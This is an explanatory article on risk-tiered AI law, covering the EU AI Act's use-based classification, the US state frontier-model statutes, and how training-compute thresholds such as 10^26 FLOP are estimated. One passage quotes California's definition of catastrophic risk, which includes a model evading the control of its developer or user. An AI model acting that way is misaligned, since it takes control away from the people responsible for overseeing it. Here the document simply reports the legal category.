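# Risk-tiered regulation of AI: classification, compute thresholds, infrastructure duties and enforcement

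## What a risk-tiered AI law is

A risk-tiered AI law sorts AI into legal categories, called tiers, by how much harm it could do, and attaches heavier duties to the more dangerous tiers. Software in the bottom tier usually carries no special duty. A company in the top tier may have to publish its safety plans, report accidents to the state, pay an outside auditor or, under the strictest proposals, stop. The European Union's AI Act has this structure, and so do the laws that California, New York and Illinois adopted in 2025 and 2026 for companies that train the most capable models. Congress has several similar bills before it but has enacted none.

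### Why sort AI by danger

The term "artificial intelligence" covers systems whose risks differ too much for one rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that spam filters and translation tools have run in the background for decades, while the newest general-purpose models could, without safeguards, contribute to severe and perhaps irreversible harm. A single rule would be either far too strict for a spam filter or too weak for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

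Cost is the other reason, and California's legislators wrote it into Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The bill's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, describe a law aimed at the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are, and if the fears turn out to be wrong, a narrow law will have imposed costs on only a few companies.

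Nobody can tell how dangerous a model will be before someone has trained and tested it, so legislators sort by something they can measure, such as computing power or revenue, and hope that it tracks danger. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advise policymakers to plan for replacing the measure itself as well as updating the threshold. In another finding, the California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need a further law.

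### The basic vocabulary

A *model* is a trained network, made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. A *system* is a product built on one or more models, such as a chatbot with its interface, filters and search tools. Statutes do not always distinguish the two (SB 53 defines an AI model as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system"), but the difference matters because one model can be part of thousands of systems whose dangers have little in common. The laws for advanced AI concern *foundation models*, which SB 53 defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. European law calls them general-purpose models.

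The *developer* trains or supplies the AI, and the *deployer* puts it to use. When a hospital buys a note-taking assistant, the hospital is the deployer. The state laws on advanced models apply to developers. Buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically bring a business under New York's developer rules, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a National Law Review compliance guide. In the California and New York statutes, however, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to third parties, which a developer does when it releases the model.

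A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures how much computing went into the model, and a *compute threshold* is a total above which a legal duty or presumption applies. California and New York both set theirs at 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that total, while 100,000 such chips running at full speed would need less than two weeks. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model above a law's compute threshold.

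The harm that the American laws aim at has a precise definition. In SB 53, a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition also limits how the harm comes about. The model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
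- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that the public can already find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not contribute materially. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote New York's law, repeats the definition almost word for word.

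The definition excludes many real harms, such as discrimination in hiring or sixty deaths in sixty separate incidents. It also appears to exclude a billion-dollar hack that a human directs throughout, because a cyberattack counts only when the model acts without meaningful oversight. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would narrow that gap. Its definition also covers help with a cyber weapon, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

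*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. Suppose a state requires annual audits and Congress then passes a law that requires only disclosure. The state's audit duty falls if the federal law is a "ceiling" but survives if it is a "floor", which lets states be stricter. How much this matters depends on how far the state laws differ, and lawyers disagree about that. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonized and a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork.

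### Uses, models and developers

A legislator can sort AI by its use. The EU AI Act does this for most products, so the same model may be subject to heavy duties in a hiring tool and none in a video game. This approach suits harms that depend on context, but it works badly for foundation models because their developers cannot list every use in advance and no customer will declare the most feared uses.

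A law can instead classify the model itself, regardless of how anyone later uses it. It can use a compute threshold or a *capability threshold*, which is a level of demonstrated ability, such as useful help with a biological weapon. The EU AI Act also has a tier of this kind, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Legislators can also sort developers by revenue or by how much they spend on AI. The justification is that a small firm may not have the money for safety documentation and auditors. But a company's revenue does not make its model more or less dangerous, and it is easy to confuse a developer's ability to comply with the risk its model poses. For example, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, calls the bill a risk-based framework and then explains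 that its requirements depend on the size of the developer.

Most of the laws combine these methods. SB 53 classifies first by model and then by company. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a *large frontier developer* and has extra duties. Anyone in the AI business who is not a frontier developer has no duties as a developer under that part of the law.

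### The ladder of duties

Once the tiers exist, each of them needs a duty, or a decision to impose none. The options form a rough ladder, from the least restrictive to the most:

1. No duty. The developer answers only to the general law that binds every business.
2. Disclosure. The developer publishes facts about its model or its safety practices. The main document is usually a *safety framework*, a written account of how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.
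3. Incident reporting. The developer tells a government office, within a deadline, when something has gone wrong. The statutes call an event that triggers this duty a *critical safety incident*.
4. Testing. The developer must evaluate the model for dangerous abilities, normally before release.
5. Independent audit. An outside body checks whether the developer obeys the law or its own safety framework.
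6. Prior approval. The developer may not release the model, or perhaps even train it, until a regulator agrees.
7. Prohibition. Nobody may build, release or use the thing in question.

A *transparency law* stops at disclosure and incident reporting. SB 53 is the standard example because a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or at release, but doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach". That is fair, though a large frontier developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so breaking its own commitments is a violation. It must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, which goes partway toward a testing requirement. But the developer chooses the danger thresholds and the methods, and the statute sets no test that a model has to pass.

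A *licensing law* requires a developer to get the regulator's approval before releasing a model, as most countries require for new medicines. If the regulator does nothing, the developer cannot release the model, whereas under a transparency law such as SB 53 it can.

None of the three state laws is a licensing law in this sense, and neither is the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July 2026, the bill would license the outside verifiers who assess the largest developers, but it would not require a permit for the models themselves. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a strong power, but developers could still release models by default. If a developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the suspension, whereas licensing puts the burden of justification on the developer.

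Some bills address the highest risk tier. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of AI superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

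How strict a law should be depends a good deal on how far one trusts the tests of AI models. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, and they recommend policies that generate evidence. On that view, a regulator with the power to approve models today would have no settled grounds for its decisions, and disclosure is the way to acquire some. But they also accept that some harms could be irreversible, and a report of such a harm arrives too late to prevent it. A pure transparency law is therefore a bet that warning signs will come before a catastrophe and that someone will have the power to act on them.

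### Where the main laws stand in December 2026

The 10^26 figure is older than any of the state statutes. It entered US policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government on the training and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty, but the California and New York laws use the same figure and the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

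California legislated first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, as the law firm Goodwin recounts in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which she signed the following March, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois then went further than either state. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, as Levi and colleagues report. That requirement starts only in 2028, so no developer has yet had to undergo such an audit under state law.

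| Instrument | What it sorts | Highest rung | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Uses, plus general-purpose models | Prohibition, for a few uses | In force since 1 August 2024; duties begin in stages |
| California SB 53 | Models, then developers | Incident reporting | Law since 29 September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Models, then developers | Incident reporting | Law since 19 December 2025, with amendments of 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
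| Illinois SB 315 | Models, then developers | Independent audit | Law since 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Federal bills | Mostly models and developers | Prohibition, in the strictest bill | None enacted |

At the federal level, the Trump administration has largely preferred voluntary safeguards, as Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie observed in November 2026. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since been rewriting it. Her new version would let stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report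 that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Two companies and the choices in front of a drafter

Two invented companies make it easier to see what a given rule does.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
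|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $700 million | $80 million |
| Spending on models over three years | $1.2 billion | $300 million |
| Active parameters in its one model | 400 billion | 300 billion |
| Training data | 60 trillion tokens | 70 trillion tokens |

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and active parameters are those the model uses on any given piece of text. A token is a word or part of a word.

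Both training runs took somewhat more than 10^26 FLOP by the usual estimate, so a law that classified only models would treat the two companies alike. SB 53 also classifies developers. Developer A is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a safety framework, while Developer B is only a "frontier developer" and does not have to. If training compute is a fair guide to danger, Developer B's model is nearly as dangerous as Developer A's. Whether the lighter treatment is sensible relief for a small firm or a gap in the law depends on what the tiers are for.

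Anyone who drafts a law for companies like these has to settle, more or less in this order:

1. whether to classify AI by what people use it for, and which uses belong in which tier;
2. how much training compute moves a model into a higher tier, and how to count it;
3. whether to add a test of company size, which separates Developer A from Developer B, or a test of dangerous capability, which may not;
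4. what the developers in each tier must publish and report;
5. who evaluates the models, and who audits the developers;
6. whether the suppliers of chips, cloud computing and data centers should carry duties too;
7. what the penalties are, and which office enforces them;
8. how much of all this Congress should put into federal law;
9. what the states may still require once it has.

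## Classifying AI by what it is used for

The EU AI Act is the fullest attempt so far to base legal duties on what AI is used for. It classifies a system by its *intended purpose*, which is the use that the *provider* (the Act's term for the supplier) intends and describes in its instructions and sales material. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is the provider of that product.

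### The procedure, step by step

The Act covers only systems that infer their outputs from the input they receive. Software that follows fixed rules alone is outside it, and so are military systems and some scientific ones. The provider of any other system goes through these steps:

1. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as government-run social scoring and subliminal manipulation. If the system is for one of these, the provider may not sell it.
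2. Article 6(1) makes a system high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI in many medical devices enters the tier this way.
3. Annex III lists sensitive uses in fields such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system for a listed use is high-risk unless the next step takes it out.
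4. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm.
5. Article 50 requires disclosure. People must know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and synthetic text, images, audio and video must carry a machine-readable mark.
6. Anything left over has almost no duties under the Act, which only encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

Step 4 needs the most care. The text of the rule, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, ties the exemption to systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider must intend the system to do one of four things:

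- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- do preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed fields.

A system that profiles people is high-risk even if it meets one of these conditions. In EU law, *profiling* is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. Article 6 gives no reason for the override. A plausible reason is that the four conditions describe work that leaves the judgement of a person to someone else, while a profile is already such a judgement. For example, a recruiter who receives 300 applicants scored out of 100 probably won't assess them all again from their CVs.

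The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before the sale, register the system in an EU database and show the document to a national authority on request. Classification therefore still requires case-by-case judgement, even with the lists. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) observes that providers and deployers will have to assess risk when they classify their systems, as will the Commission when it updates Annex III.

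### Three products

The table takes three products through the steps.

| Step | Tool that ranks job applicants | Customer-service chatbot | Software that only reformats CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice? | No | No | No |
| Safety component or product under Annex I? | No | No | No |
| Annex III use? | Yes, recruitment | No | Yes, if the vendor makes it for recruiters |
| Exempt under Article 6(3)? | No, it profiles applicants | Does not arise | Yes, as a narrow procedural task |
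| Article 50 disclosure? | Only if it also chats with applicants or writes text | Yes | Usually not |
| Result | High-risk | Disclosure only | No high-risk duties, but the vendor must document and register the exemption |

The ranking tool stays high-risk because it scores people on their personal data, even if, as its vendor will probably argue, it only prepares for a recruiter's final choice. If the tool also interviews applicants by chat, its provider must meet the Article 50 duty as well as the high-risk ones. Because of this overlap, scholars count the Act's tiers differently. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* has three levels, while *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) has four, including "limited risk" for systems under Article 50, and allows a system to be in two categories at once.

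A chatbot's tier can change with its use. A retailer's chatbot that tracks parcels needs only the notice and the machine-readable mark. A bank's version that also assesses customers' creditworthiness is high-risk because that use is on the Annex III list.

The CV software may not count as AI under the Act, which doesn't cover a script that moves text between fields by fixed rules. If it uses a language model, a careful vendor would assume that the employment entry in Annex III covers it and then rely on the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The Act's preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. Article 50 has its own exception for standard editing that doesn't substantially change the input. This analysis holds only while the software does nothing but restructure CVs. If the next release also rates each applicant's likely fit, the software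 profiles people and becomes high-risk.

### What a high-risk provider must do

The vendor of the ranking tool must do most of the work before the first sale. It must identify how the tool could harm applicants, reduce those risks, and examine the tool's data. A tool trained on ten years of a company's hiring decisions, for example, may reproduce that company's prejudices. The vendor must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give employers usable instructions, and design the tool so that a person can oversee and overrule it. The tool must be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, and the vendor must run a quality-management system.

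The provider then carries out a *conformity assessment*, a formal check that the system meets the requirements, and registers the system. For most Annex III uses, the provider may do the assessment itself. After the sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The requirements are broad enough that *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which had four raters review them, lists 40 distinct sources of AI risk that a provider has to consider.

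A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that compliance would cost a company of 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of German AI startups, repeats that estimate. The median startup in its sample had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total, depending on the tier, so one high-risk product could use up roughly a tenth to a fifth of that. The institute warns that such costs are hard to estimate, and the Act gives small firms some relief, such as simpler documentation.

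### The delay of 2026

As of December 2026, no provider has to do any of this yet. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
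| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Generative systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had no such grace period and had to carry the marks from that date, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

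The regulation's preamble justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. Standards matter because a provider that follows an official one can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, each provider has to guess how much accuracy or oversight is enough. Article 6 also obliged the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but it issued only a draft, on 19 May. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act*, the consultation ran until 23 June and the final version will not be binding unless the Court of Justice affirms it. The appliedAI Institute also recommended the delay, to give companies time to apply the standards.

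The argument against the delay is that an applicant whom a ranking tool unfairly rejects in early 2027 will have none of the high-risk protections that would have applied under the original timetable. The delay also disadvantages providers that prepared for August 2026, because they spent money that their competitors can now hold back for another 16 months. Missing standards are a good reason to postpone a formal conformity assessment, but a weaker reason to postpone requirements for logs and instructions, which a competent vendor could produce without those standards.

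### Attempts to classify real systems

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. In *AI Act* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 systems under drafts of the Act, taking them from a public library of business uses such as marketing, purchasing and accounting. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and one system as possibly banned. It could not classify the other 40%, so the share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Nine of the ten human-resources systems were high-risk, while seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Much of the doubt came from undefined terms. For instance, appliedAI could not tell whether software that predicts when a machine will fail is a "safety component" of the machine if it runs somewhere else.

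*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* used the final text and a much larger sample of 628 German AI startups with 2,451 use cases. Five language models voted on the tier of each use case based on descriptions on company websites, and human experts then reviewed the labels. They could not classify 69 startups, or 11%. Of the remaining 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties, 48.3% were low-risk and none had a banned system.

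The institute concludes that the high-risk share is well above the Commission's estimate, but the two figures are not really comparable. The Commission estimated a share of applications, whereas the institute counted startups, which had about four use cases each on average, and gave each startup the tier of its riskiest one. The institute also did not apply the Article 6(3) exemption, which can only lower the count. The human reviewers saw the models' labels before deciding, which may have swayed them, but they did overrule the models, especially by moving startups from high-risk to low-risk. Of the 270 startups they finally rated low-risk, 49 had come out of the models' vote as high-risk.

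Small details can change a system's risk tier. Software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers might be low-risk, but it could easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. Predictive maintenance may be low-risk in a factory and high-risk on a wind turbine, which can count as critical infrastructure. The institute doubts the Act's assumption that each system has a single intended purpose, because many startups sell one product across several industries.

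Schnitzer and colleagues built a web tool that leads users through the Act's classification steps and gave it to 78 practitioners at one company with more than 100,000 employees. In the first round, researchers watched 11 of them classify their own systems, and some went wrong at Article 5 because they considered how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended use. In the second round, the other 67 worked alone. Twenty-one reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those named the one on EU product law, which requires the user to know whether any of 20 laws requires an outside assessment. The study measured confidence and difficulty, but not how many answers were right.

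The Omnibus deals with part of this problem. Its preamble acknowledges that the old definition of "safety component" was unclear and risked pulling too many systems into the high-risk tier. Under the new approach, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Features for convenience, efficiency or user assistance don't count. This should settle many of the doubtful industrial cases, but it also makes classification depend more on how providers describe their own products.

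### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado tried to classify AI systems by the decisions they were used for rather than by product. Its AI Act, SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, treated a system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a consumer, such as one on a job or a loan. The law would have required annual impact assessments and given developers and deployers a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

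The law never took effect. Colorado postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

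Colorado's new law still classifies AI by use. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), it applies to technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision on employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education or essential government services. But it drops the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) summarizes what remains as mainly notice to consumers, an explanation after an adverse outcome and some limited rights. An employer that uses the ranking tool in Colorado will have to tell applicants about it, while the CV software probably falls outside the law because it doesn't materially influence anyone's decision. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per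 violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a "high-impact" category for AI in fields where mistakes can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, such as health care, nuclear safety, hiring and loan screening. The law requires human oversight of these systems and clear labels on products that use them, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). A separate category, "high-performance" AI, depends on the scale of the system and has its own safety duties. A system can fall into both categories and must then meet both sets of requirements, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

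The Korean law has so far had little force. The government promised a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines, as Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government used the enforcement decree to neutralize the law, and quotes official documents that aim at an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Startups complain that the wording is vague, and without enforcement it will not become clear soon which systems the category covers. In all three places, fines for neglecting duties of this kind are still in the future, and there is no record yet of whether the duties protect anyone.

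### General-purpose models and the limits of a use list

The main gap in a use list is the general-purpose model, because no customer will declare its most feared uses. Suppose Developer A sells its model as an all-round assistant. Under the six steps, it would be classified as a chatbot with disclosure duties, the same as a bot that tracks parcels, even if it could give a skilled user serious help with a pathogen.

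This problem arose early in the European debate. *Design of a Quality Management System* (2024) describes a 2022 proposal by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, to treat general-purpose AI like a high-risk system. The high-risk duties, however, suit products like the ranking tool. Representative data and a recruiter who can overrule the score help protect job applicants, but they would do very little to stop a user who is trying to make a weapon.

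Defenders of use lists can reply that most harm to individuals arises from how AI is used. When a ranking tool treats an applicant unfairly, the causes are likely to be the employer's old hiring data, the cut-off score and the recruiter's habits, none of which the developer of the underlying model can see. Even a simple statistical program that runs on a laptop can discriminate. In the German startup data, 12.6% of the 111 startups that build generative AI were high-risk, half the rate of the whole sample, so a law aimed only at the biggest models would miss most of what the EU considers sensitive. This evidence for use lists is weaker than it looks, because the study defined high-risk using the EU's own lists and could not have found a danger that they omit.

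The two positions are compatible because they concern different harms. A list of uses is not enough on its own, because some of the worst dangers come from what a model can do for anyone who has access to it. But that is no reason to drop the list for hiring, credit or policing. The EU and South Korea both use two classifications side by side, and the EU's second is the tier for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

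The new European bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material take a third approach. They apply to systems that providers built to produce such material, and also to systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it when their providers lack reasonable safeguards against it. An image generator can therefore be illegal because of what it readily produces, even if it is marketed for other uses. This approach works for harms that are easy to recognize in the output. A similar rule against help with weapons would be much harder to write, because harmless and dangerous chemistry answers can look alike.

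A system's purpose can also change after it is sold. An employer might paste 200 CVs into a general assistant and ask for the best ten. Article 25 of the Act can then make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, even though the employer has never seen the model's training data or test results. Startups that build on other companies' models have a similar problem. The appliedAI Institute expects their compliance to depend heavily on how much information the model developers share. Even the rules for a hiring tool therefore need to place some duties on the company that trained the model.

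## Setting a compute threshold

A law for companies that train general-purpose models needs a way to pick out the few models that could be dangerous. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, lists more than 3,700 models in its database, most of which could not help anyone cause a catastrophe. Testing them all for dangerous abilities would be expensive and find very little, so legislators use training computation as a cheap first filter.

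### Why computation comes first

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the fullest early case for using a compute threshold as a filter. Their argument has three steps. Models trained with more computation make smaller errors on the data they learn to predict, a relationship regular enough that researchers call it a *scaling law*. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. More capable models tend to be riskier, because a malicious user can do more with them and more people come to depend on them. Heim and Koessler admit that none of these relationships is exact and that computation is only a very crude proxy for risk.

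The advantages of a compute threshold are mostly practical. A developer knows how much compute it used before it releases a model, and can estimate the amount before training starts because booking tens of thousands of chips takes planning. A regulator can therefore ask for good security during training, before there is a finished model to test. A cloud provider can check the amount without seeing the training data or the model's design. The measure is also hard to game. A developer can adjust a model until it scores badly on a particular test, but if it cuts compute and keeps the same methods, it gets a weaker model.

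Computation also costs money, which keeps small projects below the threshold. Heim and Koessler put the final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, not counting staff or earlier experiments. They assumed a developer could rent a leading Nvidia chip, the H100, for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At that rate, Developer B's run cost about $88 million, more than the company earns in a year. A compute threshold therefore excludes companies that spend little on training but may still cover some that earn little. The threshold also gets cheaper to reach over time, because the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, according to data Heim and Koessler cite.

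### Estimating the number of operations

The usual estimate needs only two facts about a model, its number of parameters (P) and the number of tokens it was trained on (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the number of operations training performs per parameter for each token. In the *forward pass*, the model makes its prediction by multiplying each parameter by some number and adding the product to a running total, which takes 2 operations per parameter. In the *backward pass*, the training program works out how to correct the model. It takes about 2 operations per parameter to calculate how the error depends on each parameter, and another 2 to calculate how the error depends on the inputs to each layer, which the program needs to carry the correction back to the layer before.

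The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only part of the network, so it makes sense to count only the active parameters in P. The formula also omits some of the computation used to relate distant words to each other, so it underestimates the compute for models trained on very long texts.

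| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (P) | 4 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^11 |
| Training tokens (D) | 6 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^13 |
| 6 × P × D | 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP |
| With 15% more for reinforcement learning | 1.66 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.45 × 10^26 FLOP |

Developer B has the smaller model, but it trained on more text, which nearly makes up the difference.

The guidelines also allow a developer to estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. If Developer A used H100 chips at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, its run took about 81 million chip-hours, or 50,000 chips for some 67 days. The owner of the chips would have records of this kind, which an auditor could use to check the developer's figure.

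Providers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. Even with an error of that size, Developer A's true figure would be at least about 1.01 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. Developer B's could be as low as 8.8 × 10^25, which is below it.

The last row of the table adds *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a good score. The formula fits this stage less well because the model must generate its attempts, at about 2 operations per parameter for each token, before it can be trained on them. The two companies were already over 10^26 FLOP, so an extra 15% doesn't change their status. But it would push any run between about 8.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 over the threshold, making the resulting model a frontier model in California. For example, a run of 9.0 × 10^25 would rise to 1.04 × 10^26.

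Heim and Koessler would have left fine-tuning out of the compute total. They argued that scaling laws describe the main training run and that later fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model many times, and somebody would have to recalculate the total each time. These were good reasons in 2024, but the argument that fine-tuning adds little compute gets weaker as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Both the EU and California decided to count fine-tuning.

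### The thresholds in use

| Threshold | Law | Effect | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines | Indicates a general-purpose model, if the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | Computation that directly updates the parameters |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Creates a presumption of systemic risk | Computation meant to make the model more capable before deployment, including fine-tuning and some synthetic data |
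| 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53 | Makes a general-purpose model a frontier model | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |

The Sanders-Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also uses 10^25, and New York uses 10^26.

The lowest figure is about the amount of compute developers typically use to train a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission based it on eight models of roughly that size, which were trained with between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The figure is only an indication, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the figure can be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

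The Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, the computation behind all 100 counts, unless the data are public. Safety testing and failed experiments that only informed the staff do not count. The developer may also leave out the training of separate reward models, which score the main model's answers, and of any "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate.

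California's list of what counts toward the compute threshold is shorter. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data, so the same model may have a larger total under EU rules than under California's.

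In Europe, a provider should estimate a model's total training compute before the main run begins and, if it expects to pass 10^25 floating-point operations, notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep counting, because its own later training of the same model adds to the total for as long as the model is in use.

### Modifying someone else's model

Suppose another company takes Developer A's model and trains it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, that company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A third is 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5.5 × 10^25 with the reinforcement learning included. To reach the lower figure, the company would have to train the model on another 20 trillion tokens. The modified model would then be presumed to carry systemic risk like the original,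 and the company would have to notify the Commission too.

The guidelines use a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more computation for a bigger model. A fixed number would catch modest changes to large models and miss thorough changes to small ones. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed number. According to the California State Assembly, it covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model, whatever the size of the original.

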